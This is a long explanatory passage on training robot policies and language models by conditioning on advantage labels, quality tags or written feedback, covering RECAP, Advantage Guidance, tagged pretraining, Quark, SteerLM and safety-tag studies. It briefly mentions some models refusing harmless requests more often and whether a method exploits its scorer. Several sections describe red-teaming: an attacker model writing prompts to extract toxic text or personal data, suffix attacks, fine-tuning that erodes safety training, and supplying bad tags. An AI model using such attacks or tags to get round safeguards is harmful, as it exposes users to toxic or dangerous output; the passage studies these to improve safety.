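Practice didn't always help immediately. Box throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second. Each box round used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections, while each T-shirt round used 300 attempts without corrections.

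Another test targeted a single mistake by having the robot fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues present this as learning without human corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the corrections contributed.

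They also compared advantage conditioning with two other ways of using the value estimates on the T-shirt task, with the same robot data for each. One weighted the imitation loss by the exponential of the advantage, and the other was a version of PPO. Neither improved much on the model trained only on demonstrations, and both had far lower throughput than advantage conditioning. The weighted policy was reasonably reliable but slow. PPO was stable only when the researchers kept its changes to the policy very small.

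This result favors conditioning, but the test put the alternatives at a disadvantage. PPO normally collects new data every few updates, but here it had to learn from a fixed log. Both alternatives also started from a model trained without advantage labels, while RECAP's model had trained with them from the beginning. The comparison left out filtered imitation, so it doesn't show whether cloning only the positive actions would have worked as well.

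### What has followed RECAP?

*ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, included filtered imitation and dropped the assumption that human corrections are good. Operators controlled a humanoid robot by moving their own bodies, and often hesitated or pulled the hands back just after taking over. *ROVE* places a failure penalty at the end of this hesitant phase so that the phase gets a low value. Its value function also gives more weight to the better outcomes seen from similar situations instead of estimating their average.

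Over three rounds, *ROVE* raised the success rate from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. On average, it did better than RECAP and filtered imitation. Directly imitating the corrections produced a worse policy than training on demonstrations alone. *ROVE*'s value function uses bootstrapping, which RECAP had avoided.

RECAP also relies mostly on randomness and human corrections to discover new behavior. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) found that a robot policy's attempts became more alike during reinforcement learning. In one simulated test, training on the 512 most varied of 1,024 attempts worked as well as training on all of them. Their method groups demonstrations into six styles and gives the policy one style's label on each attempt. On four real tasks with 20 trials each, it raised success by an average of 6.25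 percentage points over a similar training loop without the labels, which is only about one extra success per task.

π0.7, Physical Intelligence's 2026 model, replaces the single advantage label with the speed, quality and mistake labels described earlier. Its training data includes runs that π\*0.6 produced while practicing. Ai and colleagues report that this one general model matched the separate π\*0.6 models on their own tasks and had higher throughput on varied laundry and boxes. Performance fell on all these tasks when they removed either the labels or the runs that robots had collected on their own. So the general model's skill at these tasks came partly from imitating behavior that the specialized models had already learned through practice.

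### Policies that ignore the request

Labels help only if the policy responds to them. *ALIGN* (2026) separates the problem of estimating an advantage label from that of getting it to influence the part of the model that generates actions. Zhou and Levine measured how badly the second step can fail. They trained a standard advantage-conditioned policy on 20 simulated manipulation tasks and ran several checks:

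- They replaced the true advantages with random ones and compared the resulting training gradients. The two pointed in almost the same direction, so the label had little effect on what the network learned.
- They changed the request from a low advantage to a high one. This altered the action less than half as much as changing the random numbers that the flow-matching policy starts from.
- They requested advantages from half a standard deviation to three standard deviations above the average. The success rate stayed about the same.

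A transformer with more than twice as many parameters varied its actions more but performed no better overall. The standard policy already used the type of multiplicative input that had helped in upside-down reinforcement learning, so such input wasn't enough here.

One explanation is that a log of continuous movements usually contains only one action for each exact state. The network can predict that action from the state alone, so training does little to teach it how the action should change with the label.

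A second problem would remain even if the policy followed its label perfectly. A request for one exact advantage favors actions with that advantage and discourages better ones. Guidance makes this worse. Suppose the label y equals the advantage plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Ordinary guidance then produces

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\exp\!\left(-\frac{w\,(y - A(s,a))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

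which peaks at A = y and falls off on both sides. A higher weight only makes the peak narrower. The yes-or-no labels of RECAP and of Frans and colleagues avoid this problem, because "positive" covers everything above the threshold, but they also hide how good each action is.

Zhou and Levine solve it by using two requests, a high one y₊ and a low one y₋:

$$\nabla_a \log \pi_0(a \mid s) + w\,\nabla_a \log\dfrac{\pi(a \mid s, y_+)}{\pi(a \mid s, y_-)}.$$

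The squared advantage appears in both conditioned policies and cancels in the ratio. What remains is the gradient of

$$\log\big[\pi_0(a \mid s)\exp(A(s,a)/\beta)\big], \qquad \frac{1}{\beta} = \frac{w\,(y_+ - y_-)}{\sigma^2}.$$

This is the best policy under KL-regularized reinforcement learning, and it always prefers a higher advantage. With w = 1 and σ = 1, the two kinds of guidance multiply an action's original probability by these factors, before rescaling:

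| Advantage of the action | Request for exactly 1 | Contrast between +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 55 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 403 |

The request for exactly 1 ranks the best action last.

The trained model follows the formula only loosely. In 20 of the experiments, σ was 0.1, which gives 1/β = 200 even at a weight of 1. If the policy followed the formula exactly, it would almost always choose the best action available. The method also works with σ = 0, where the formula divides by zero. The derivation also applies to finished actions, while the program has to apply the correction to partly formed ones.

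### Making the label matter

For the contrast to have any effect, the policy must respond differently to the two requests. Zhou and Levine made two changes to training.

The first method splits the policy into two networks. One imitates the data without using the label, and the second learns only a correction to add to the first network's output. Since the first network predicts everything it can from the state, the second can reduce the error further mainly by using the label.

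The second change, *action imagination*, adds training examples. For every recorded action, the cloned policy generates seven others in the same state. The value function estimates the advantage of all eight, and each action is labeled with its advantage relative to the others. The correction network then trains on all eight. Because they share a state, it has to use the labels to tell them apart.

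Each change made the policy more responsive, and combining them worked best. The requested advantage now affected the action more than the random starting numbers did.

The full method, Advantage Guidance, had the highest average over the 26 tasks. The table compares it with the policy conditioned on advantage in the standard way, the method of Frans and colleagues, and the strongest method that trains a policy directly to maximize the estimated value:

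| Tasks | Standard conditioning | Guidance with yes-or-no labels | Direct maximization | Advantage Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one cube (5) | 91.8 | 84.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| Moving two cubes (5) | 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Drawer, window and buttons (5) | 91.5 | 92.9 | 73.8 | 86.0 |
| Button puzzle (5) | 2.9 | 1.5 | 63.8 | 79.3 |
| Near-expert demonstrations (6) | 56.0 | 69.4 | 68.6 | 83.1 |
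| All 26 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 62.4 | 70.7 |

About two thirds of Advantage Guidance's improvement over standard conditioning comes from the five puzzle tasks, where standard conditioning almost always failed. But on one task in the third row, Advantage Guidance succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 80% for standard conditioning.

The training changes seem to matter more than the new guidance formula on the first 20 tasks, where a policy trained with both changes did about equally well with contrastive guidance, ordinary guidance or a single high request. Contrastive guidance helped substantially on the six tasks with near-expert demonstrations, which cover a narrower range of actions.

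A simple alternative is to sample several actions from a cloned policy and perform the one with the highest estimated value. With enough samples, this slightly beat Advantage Guidance on the first 20 tasks, but it did worse on the other six and needed much more computation for each action.

These gains make the policy depend more on its value function. A recorded run is labeled with the return it actually earned, but an imagined action can only be labeled with an estimate. If the estimate is too high, the policy learns to associate a bad action with a high label. Zhou and Levine leave open how well their method works with noisy estimates, and they haven't tested it on real robots.

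### Why asking too strongly backfires

A requested advantage, like a requested return, can be too high for the data. When Zhou and Levine gave their trained policy a single very high advantage, success dropped sharply on the near-expert datasets and on the button puzzle. Few recorded or imagined actions had such high labels, so the network had to extrapolate. Contrasting +1 with −1 avoids this problem because both labels are common in training. The guidance weight then sets how strongly the policy favors better actions.

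But too large a weight causes its own trouble. Suppose operators who steer the cup robot toward the hall turn the wheel by 0 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The better-than-usual examples average half a degree to the right, with the same spread. Guidance then gives an average turn of 0.5 × w degrees:

| Guidance weight | Average turn to the right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 degrees |
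| 3 | 1.5 degrees |
| 10 | 5 degrees |

A turn of 5 degrees is five standard deviations from normal, so the log contains practically no examples of it. The data supports turning slightly further right, but guidance extends that trend to a point where the robot may hit the door frame. In the exact formula, an action the behavior policy never takes keeps a probability of zero. A trained network doesn't enforce this, and its predictions are least reliable where it has seen no data.

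Amin and colleagues saw this on their robots, where high weights pushed actions to the edge of what the model had learned and made movements too aggressive. They relied mainly on the threshold instead and added weights of 1.5 to 2.5 where useful. Ai and colleagues used weights from 1.3 to 2.2 for π0.7. A stricter threshold still selects actions that a person or robot performed, but it leaves fewer of them to learn from.

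## What happens when a language model is trained on text tagged by quality?

RECAP marks a good action with a short text label in the policy's input. Researchers had already tried the same method on language models, whose actions are the words they write. A language model gets most of its knowledge during *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. That text includes insults, private phone numbers and sloppy code, and a model that learns to predict them can also produce them.

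### Marking each sentence good or bad

*Conditional training* changes the text and keeps the learning rule:

1. A program splits every document into segments, such as sentences or lines of code.
2. A scorer, for example a classifier that recognizes insults, gives each segment x a score R(x).
3. If the score reaches a threshold, the program puts a "good" token before the segment. Otherwise it puts a "bad" token there. These are called *control tokens*.
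4. The model trains on the tagged text by ordinary next-token prediction.
5. To generate text, someone starts the model from the "good" token.

For a document with segments x¹ to xⁿ and control tokens c¹ to cⁿ, training maximizes

$$\log \pi(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots, c^n, x^n).$$

This is success conditioning, and the threshold determines what counts as a success. The scorer always gives a segment the same tag, so conditioning exactly on "good" excludes every "bad" segment. If 30% of the replies in a forum are insults, all tagged "bad", an ordinary model writes an insult 30% of the time, while an ideal tagged model never does when prompted with "good". *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats tagged pretraining as one of several ways to condition a language model on evidence about what people prefer.

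### The founding experiment

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small models from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens each. The models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. There were three tasks, each with its own scorer:

| Task | Training text | What counts as "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid offensive language | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection | A classifier puts the chance that the sentence is toxic below about 0.06% |
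| Avoid personal information | Documents from the Pile | A detector finds no names, addresses, phone numbers and so on |
| Follow Python's style guide | 1.5 million Python files | A style checker finds no violation in the line |

They compared ordinary pretraining with five ways of using the scores. Besides conditional training, these were:

- filtering, which discards documents with a low average score and repeats the others to fill the same training budget
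- unlikelihood training, which pushes down the probability of every token in a low-scored segment
- reward-weighted regression, which multiplies each segment's loss by an exponential of its score
- advantage-weighted regression, which does the same after subtracting an estimated value from the score.

The researchers then sampled 4,096 short texts from each model and scored them. Average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. It was still falling when training ended. To check that the models had kept their general ability, Korbak and colleagues measured how far the models' predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Conditional training was best on both measures for toxicity. On the other two tasks, no method beat it on both.

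Filtering came closest to matching conditional training overall. It produced cleaner Python, but it moved the model furthest from GPT-3 on two of the three tasks. The two weighting methods removed little bad text. Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity but poorly on the other two tasks.

The conditionally trained models were slightly better than ordinary ones at guessing the last word of a passage. After fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks, they came closer to the ordinary model's performance than models trained with the other methods. But they solved fewer coding problems than the ordinary model, and filtering did as well as conditional training or better. The conditionally trained models also produced somewhat less varied text.

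These are strong results for such a simple change, but the models were very small even for 2023. The scorers that tagged the training text also graded the output, so the experiment couldn't detect anything the scorers miss.

### Prompts written to provoke bad output

A model that behaves well when it writes freely may still behave badly when provoked. Korbak and colleagues had another language model play the attacker. In each of ten rounds, the attacker received four prompts that had worked well so far and wrote 20 new ones.

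On toxicity and personal information, the average response from the conditionally trained model remained better than the ordinary model's after all ten rounds, by up to a factor of ten. But the attacks kept improving, with no sign of leveling off. The worst single prompts are less flattering to conditional training:

| Task | Worst prompt against ordinary model | Worst prompt against conditionally trained model |
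|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (probability) | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information (items per character) | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style (violations per character) | 0.41 | 0.71 |

The prompt that extracted the most personal information from the conditionally trained model was a list of made-up email addresses, which the model presumably continued. The Python figures count violations in the prompt itself, so they exaggerate the model's own violations. Still, starting with the "good" tag didn't stop these models from continuing a pattern in the prompt.

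### Tagging from the start or at the end

Developers usually pretrain on untagged text and correct the model's behavior afterwards. To imitate this, Korbak and colleagues trained models normally for the first 50% or 90% of training and used feedback only for the rest. On the task of avoiding personal information, where lower scores are better, conditional training throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when feedback was used for the last half and 0.0023 when it was used for the last tenth. The model trained with tags throughout also needed ten rounds of attacks to become as bad as a fine-tuned model was after one.

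The comparison doesn't separate the effect of starting early from that of tagging more text, because the models that started later also saw fewer tags. It also leaves out reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the usual method of correction, which the researchers tried but dropped because their results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning.

### What can a model learn from text it shouldn't imitate?

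One reason to tag bad text rather than filter it out is that a model can still learn from it, just as a robot can learn useful skills from bad runs. A rude comment about a football match still contains grammar, names and facts about football, which a filter would discard. Korbak and colleagues also cite earlier findings that filtering can harm a model's general ability and amplify social biases, for instance when a toxicity filter removes too much text by or about minorities.

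Tags also preserve context. Suppose a forum thread contains an insult followed by a calm reply. If each sentence is tagged, "bad" precedes the insult and "good" precedes the reply, so the model can learn from an example of a good response to an insult. A filter that drops the whole thread removes that example. This may be part of why Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each sentence worked substantially better than tagging each document.

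A third possibility is that a model must be able to recognize harmful text to avoid it. Predicting the control tokens trains this ability, because the model must estimate from the text so far how likely the next sentence is to be bad.

### Quark: sort, tag, sample, repeat

Control tokens can also correct a model that has finished pretraining. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, combined them with a loop like that of upside-down reinforcement learning:

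1. The model writes continuations for a set of prompts, and a scorer rates them.
2. A program sorts everything collected so far by score and divides it into equal groups, usually five. Each group has its own reward token.
3. The model trains to predict the texts in all the groups, each preceded by its group's token. A KL penalty keeps it close to the original model.
4. The model writes new continuations starting from the top token. They join the collection, and the program sorts it again.

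Since the groups are relative, the top token stands for a higher standard as the collection improves.

The main test used GPT-2 Large and prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Lu and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each test prompt. The comparison includes PPO:

| Measure | Original GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the worst continuation, on average | 0.527 | 0.218 | 0.196 |
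| Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| The same for story prompts unlike those in training | 61.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Perplexity on the original kind of prompt | 11.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |

*Perplexity* measures how improbable the text is according to a larger language model, so a lower number suggests more natural writing. Quark did slightly better than PPO on every line and needed no separate value network. It was also slightly better at steering text toward positive or negative sentiment. Human judges mostly saw no difference in toxicity between Quark and PPO. On the original kind of prompt, they rated each one less toxic than the other in 12% of comparisons. On the story prompts, they rated Quark less toxic in 15% and PPO in 8%. They found Quark's text more fluent in both settings.

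Quark's variants help separate the effects of conditioning, filtering and fresh data. In one variant, new text came from the original model instead of the improving one, and average worst-case toxicity was 0.291, compared with 0.194 for the full method. Conditioning on the original model's text achieved a good part of the reduction, and sampling from the improving model added the rest.

Training on only the top fifth, still marked with its token, lowered toxicity further, to 0.115. But the text became odder, with perplexity rising from 12.7 to 21.9, and more repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the small set of top texts. Training on the top fifth without reward tokens lowered toxicity only to 0.263. In this experiment, including the worse texts in training mainly helped preserve the quality of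 the writing.

### SteerLM: several ratings at once

A single score can't distinguish a helpful but dull answer from a funny but useless one. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, conditioned on seven ratings from 0 to 9: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humor, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model learns to predict people's ratings from 48,800 rated conversations.
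2. It then rates these and another 348,600 conversations, most of which had no such ratings. This also evens out differences between strict and lenient raters.
3. A second model trains to write the recorded answer given the question and the ratings.
4. This model answers the training questions with a requested quality of 9. The first model rates the answers, and the second trains again on its own answers with the ratings they received.

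The last step is hindsight relabeling. If an answer written for quality 9 gets a 6, it becomes an example of quality 6. The requests in this step use only combinations of ratings that occur in the data.

For testing, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and every other attribute to 0, then had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 questions. A SteerLM model with 43 billion parameters scored 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's total, and a 13-billion-parameter version scored 102.6%. An open model with 30 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback, scored 94.2%. The models differed in their pretraining and data as well as in their method, so the ranking can't show that conditioning beats reinforcement learning. Conditioning does let users ask the same model for dry or humorous answers, or have it play a rude character in a game, which a single fixed reward can't offer.

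*HelpSteer* (2023) applied SteerLM to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), pointed out that nothing in the original method makes the answers match the requested ratings. Zhou and Levine found the same problem in robot policies. The revised version, SteerLM 2.0, samples several answers to each request and trains the model toward the distribution that the rating model implies. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), which uses written comments as the condition, reimplemented SteerLM for comparison and found another weakness. The model drifted far from its starting point and had very high perplexity, unlike models trained with two other methods. SteerLM trains largely on conversations the model did not generate and, unlike Quark, has no penalty for such drift.

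### Safety tags in larger pretraining runs

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added tags to the pretraining data of models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens. They used only a warning tag, which marked potentially unsafe content. They inserted it at a random 5% of positions in unsafe text and never in safe text. The models learned to predict it like any other token.

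To avoid the warning tag during generation, the program extends several candidate texts at each step and checks the model's probability that the tag comes next. It discards the half with the highest probability and keeps the most natural of the rest. Korbak and colleagues generate text given the label. This search uses the other side of the Bayes formula, the probability of the label given the text.

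The researchers also changed the data itself. They had a language model rewrite unsafe passages with explanatory context, turn the worst ones into conversations where an assistant refuses, and write moral lessons based on them. All models then went through the same safety training, after which they resisted nearly all harmful requests. The differences appeared once the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless math problems, which is known to erode safety training:

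| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The above plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The above plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The above plus warning tags and the search that avoids them | 8.4% |

The second row is evidence against plain filtering, at least for this kind of safety. Maini and colleagues' explanation is that the model never saw unsafe patterns, so it never learned how to respond to them. The last row shows a large gain, but that result combines the tag with a special way of generating text.

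In another comparison, harmful requests succeeded about 30% of the time when the tags appeared only during fine-tuning and about 8% of the time when they appeared in pretraining. This agrees with the 2023 result, but here too the timing of the tags wasn't the only difference between the models. The model tagged only during fine-tuning was pretrained on ordinary data, without the rewritten passages, refusals and lessons.

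### Is earlier always better?

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers should tag from the first token, as these studies seem to suggest. They repeated the pretraining but began with safe text only, then added the rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth model was trained only on safe text.

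With ordinary sampling, the pretrained models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. After the math fine-tuning, switching at 20% worked best. With the search that avoids the warning tag, tagging from the start worked best at all three stages of testing. The models tagged from the start also had the clearest internal separation between safe and unsafe text, which fits the idea that the search depends on extensive training with the warning tag.

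An automated attack reversed this last result. It looked for strings of characters that make the model comply when added to a harmful request. The tag-avoiding search was much more robust to this attack in models that had switched at 20% or 60% than in models tagged from the start. Sam and colleagues haven't established what causes the timing effects. The models also differ in how much tagged and rewritten text they were trained on, although safety didn't simply rise with the amount.

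So including tagged unsafe text at some point in training seems to matter more than including it from the beginning. Tagging from the beginning does little harm to general ability, with an average of 37.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 36.1% for training on safe text only. But it did make the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often when used with tag-avoiding search.

### Tags that name the source

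A web page's address can serve as a ready-made label. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed the site's name before each document and removed it for the last 10% of training. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched an ordinary one trained on 50% more data. Performance improved at all four sizes tested, up to 8 billion parameters, though with only one training run each.

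Replacing each site name with a random string worked just as well, so the tags helped by showing which documents belong together, not by teaching the model to trust good sites. Gao and colleagues suggest that this grouping either helps the model organize what it learns or lets it learn on its own which groups are useful.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that neither quality scores nor topic labels speed up training as URLs do. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), traced the quality scores' failure to how coarse they were. The dataset's rounded scores had only three levels, because its makers had already removed the worst pages. With about ten times as many levels, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The final differences were small. Models averaged 47.3 on nine benchmarks with fine scores, 46.6 with coarse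 scores and 46.7 with no label. Coarse scores did help a little (47.1) when they came after the document, so that the model had to predict them.

These studies measure how fast a model learns, but a coarse tag can steer a model's output even if it doesn't speed up learning. Korbak and colleagues, for example, used only two tokens, the coarsest label possible.

It's harder to tell how widely developers tag the data for their largest models. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google got good results on toxicity in PaLM 2 (2023) with control tokens on only part of the pretraining data. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* documentation lists safety filtering among the steps for preparing training data. A developer can filter out the worst text and tag the rest.

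### When the tag is missing

A model that has always seen a tag in training may do worse without one than an ordinary model trained without tags, because it has never learned what to do when the tag is missing. In theory, it should fall back on the average of its training text, good and bad together. But when Gao and colleagues kept the site names throughout training and then tested without them, the model's average score was 50.3, compared with 55.7 for the ordinary model. On one set of difficult science questions, it scored 28.8, compared with 42.7.

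Leaving out some tags in training fixes this. The final untagged phase raised the average to 56.7, and leaving 10% of the data untagged throughout gave 56.4. Fan and colleagues also drop 10% of their labels, and Korbak and colleagues left 1% of segments untagged. Guided robot policies also need some training data without tags.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that tagged pretraining improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on tasks with short ones. A long prompt probably gives the model enough clues to infer the missing tag.

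### When an attacker supplies it

A model trained on text tagged as bad can also produce bad text on request. In Quark, toxicity rose steadily from the best reward token to the worst at every stage of training. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the low-reward tokens from the model before releasing it, which they say would make bad output less likely but not impossible. Korbak and colleagues prevent their models from generating the "bad" token, and a company that runs its own model can also strip control tokens from what users type. Neither measure constrains someone who has the weights and can retrain them.

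Tags made of ordinary text, such as web addresses, are harder to guard because anyone can type them. Gao and colleagues made up an address for a quiz site, and putting it before common-knowledge questions improved their model's answers. On one such test, the model scored 60.9 when the prompt began with the name of a real trivia site and 53.6 when it began with the name of a forum known for offensive posts. Starting with Wikipedia's address made the model's free writing less toxic.

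The best argument for filtering is that it is hard to get a model to reveal what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which Sam and colleagues cite as the main work in favor of filtering, argues that filtering pretraining data gives openly released models safeguards that resist tampering.

The two sides are partly concerned with different harms. An insult is harmful because the model produces it, and every model has learned the words. For this kind of harm, tagged examples help the model recognize and avoid the behavior, and the results of Maini, Sam and their colleagues favor keeping them. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous because of the information they contain. Tagging them leaves that information in the model, and an attacker may be able to get it out by changing the tag. The experiments with harmful requests mostly measured whether a small model complied, and they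 provide little evidence about whether its answers would have helped the person asking.

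## Can written feedback take the place of a score?

Suppose two answers each get 8 out of 10. One is correct but repeats itself, and the other is concise but full of typos. A model trained on the score alone can't tell them apart, so a request for an 8 could produce either fault. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar pair of comments to show what a score leaves out. SteerLM's seven ratings record more, but only about qualities someone chose in advance, and none covers typos.

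Some feedback, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", has no obvious numerical equivalent. Scores are also hard to compare across tasks, because an easy math problem earns praise far more often than a hard programming problem. A comment can also point to the mistake or suggest a fix. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places written feedback between scores, which are easy to collect but carry little information, and full demonstrations, which are more informative but hard to collect.

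A program can condition a model on written feedback by putting a comment before the question and training the model to predict the answer that received the comment. After training, a user puts praise in the same place. This is return conditioning with a sentence instead of a number. A pretrained language model can learn what a control token means only from the training examples, but it has already learned roughly what "correct but too long" means from pretraining.

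### Two forerunners from 2023

In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) trained models on pairs of answers that people had compared. A typical training text has the question, then the word "Bad" followed by the worse answer, then the word "Good" followed by the better one. The model sees the worse answer while it learns to predict the better one, so it can learn how they differ. At test time, it gets the question and the word "Good".

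Human judges preferred its summaries in 45% of comparisons with a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and preferred the other model's in 31%. The wording of the feedback, which came from templates filled in from ratings (such as "a good summary"), mattered much less. When judges compared the full method with a version that used only good-or-bad labels, they called 74% of the pairs ties, preferring the full method in 15% and the labels-only version in 11%.

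Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, applied hindsight relabeling to the instruction. They tell the model, "Generate a correct answer to this problem". If its answer is wrong, the program changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", so the answer becomes an example of following the instruction correctly. On 12 reasoning tasks, the method averaged about 68%, compared with 56% for filtered imitation and 35% for PPO. More than half of the lead over filtered imitation came from two tasks about tracking objects as people swap them.

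In both methods, the words gave little more information than a score would. The relabeled instruction has only two versions, so it gives the same information as a pass/fail mark.

### The policy that a comment asks for

Luo and colleagues let the comment vary freely. Let x be the question, o an answer and c a comment. The original model writes o with probability π_ref(o | x), and the reviewer then writes c with probability p(c | x, o). Their *feedback-conditional policy* aims at

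$$P(o \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\,p(c \mid x, o)}{\sum_{o'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(o' \mid x)\,p(c \mid x, o')},$$

which is the Bayes formula for conditioning with a sentence as the label.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct and short, 30% are correct and long, and 60% are wrong. A reviewer gives the comment "correct and concise" to 80% of the short correct answers, 10% of the long correct ones and none of the wrong ones. Multiplying each answer type's share by the rate at which it gets the comment gives weights of 0.08, 0.03 and 0, so a model conditioned on that comment should write a short correct answer 73% of the time and a long correct one 27% of the time.

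Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because the reviewer comments on a finished answer and the model has to choose its words before then. As with success conditioning, KL-regularized reinforcement learning has the same ideal policy if the reward is log p(c | x, o). But computing that reward requires knowing how likely the reviewer was to write that exact comment, which human reviewers can't tell us.

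Imitation avoids this problem. Luo and colleagues maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(\cdot \mid x, o)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)\big],$$

where π_θ is the model in training. This requires only sample answers and the comments they received, and nobody has to sort the comments into good and bad. As with other labels, the ideal solution is the distribution above, for every comment that occurs in the data.

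That last condition is hard to meet because reviewers seldom write the same sentence twice, whereas a score of 5 can recur thousands of times in a log. If the model treated each comment as a separate label, it would have about one example of each. The method therefore depends on the model treating comments with similar meanings alike, such as "correct and brief" and "right, and to the point".

### Asking for praise and relabeling the answer

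Luo and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For the offline stage, it wrote eight answers to each question. The researchers kept one correct and one incorrect answer per question, had the small OpenAI model GPT-5-nano comment on both, and trained Qwen to predict each answer from the question and comment. The online stage then repeats a loop:

1. The program draws a comment from a pool of praise and puts it before a question.
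2. The model writes four answers.
3. GPT-5-nano writes a fresh comment on each one.
4. The model trains to predict each answer from its fresh comment, which replaces the praise it was asked for.

This is hindsight relabeling with comments. As in upside-down reinforcement learning, the training step itself doesn't favor good answers. The improvement comes from always asking the model for answers that would earn praise when collecting new data.

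The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks. GRPO, the standard reinforcement learning method here, scores several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Filtered imitation | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Conditioning on comments, offline only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
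| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Filtered imitation, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Conditioning on comments, offline and online | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Offline, conditioning did slightly worse than imitating the correct answers. Most of the gain in mathematics came from the online rounds, which brought the method level with GRPO. The 0.3-point lead is best treated as a tie, because changing only the batch size moved the method's mathematics score from 35.3% to 38.7%, and each method led on some of the benchmarks.

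A tie is still notable because GRPO had the same reviewer. GPT-5-nano gave each answer a score and a comment, and GRPO trained on the scores. But in mathematics, developers can often train GRPO with an exact check of the final answer, and this comparison doesn't show how conditioning would do against GRPO trained that way.

Luo and colleagues say their method needs no verifier, conversion to scores or filtering, but their experiment did not avoid these entirely. The researchers gave GPT-5-nano the reference answer when it judged correctness. The offline stage excluded every question that the model always or never got right, and the researchers used GPT-5-nano's scores to choose the comments for the praise pool.

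Later in training, GPT-5-nano scored the conditioned model's answers lower than GRPO's, although the two models were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method avoids exploiting the scorer, but a gap is expected because only GRPO was trained to raise those scores. GRPO's accuracy also did not suffer in this test.

### Does the model do what the comment describes?

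To check whether the model had learned to use the comments, the researchers put four different ones before the questions in MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. They did this after offline training:

| Comment before the question | Accuracy | Answers containing code | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
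| Correct, slightly verbose, unneeded code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |
| Incoherent, incomplete and disorganized | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |

The model clearly responds to the comments, whereas Qwen's own instruction-tuned version stayed between 76% and 78% accuracy when given the same comments in its prompt. Training on bad answers didn't stop the model from giving good ones when the comment in its prompt was praise.

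But requesting praise raised the score only about 5 points above the original model's 63.8%, while requesting harsh criticism lowered it by 47. A model can give a wrong answer on request much more easily than it can solve a problem that was previously too hard for it.

The middle rows also show how far the model is from the ideal conditioned policy. Both comments call the answer correct, so the ideal policy would almost never miss a question that the original model sometimes gets right. The trained model was instead less accurate than the original. It seems to have learned the general sense of each comment without treating "correct" as a firm requirement.

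### When praise for brevity feeds on itself

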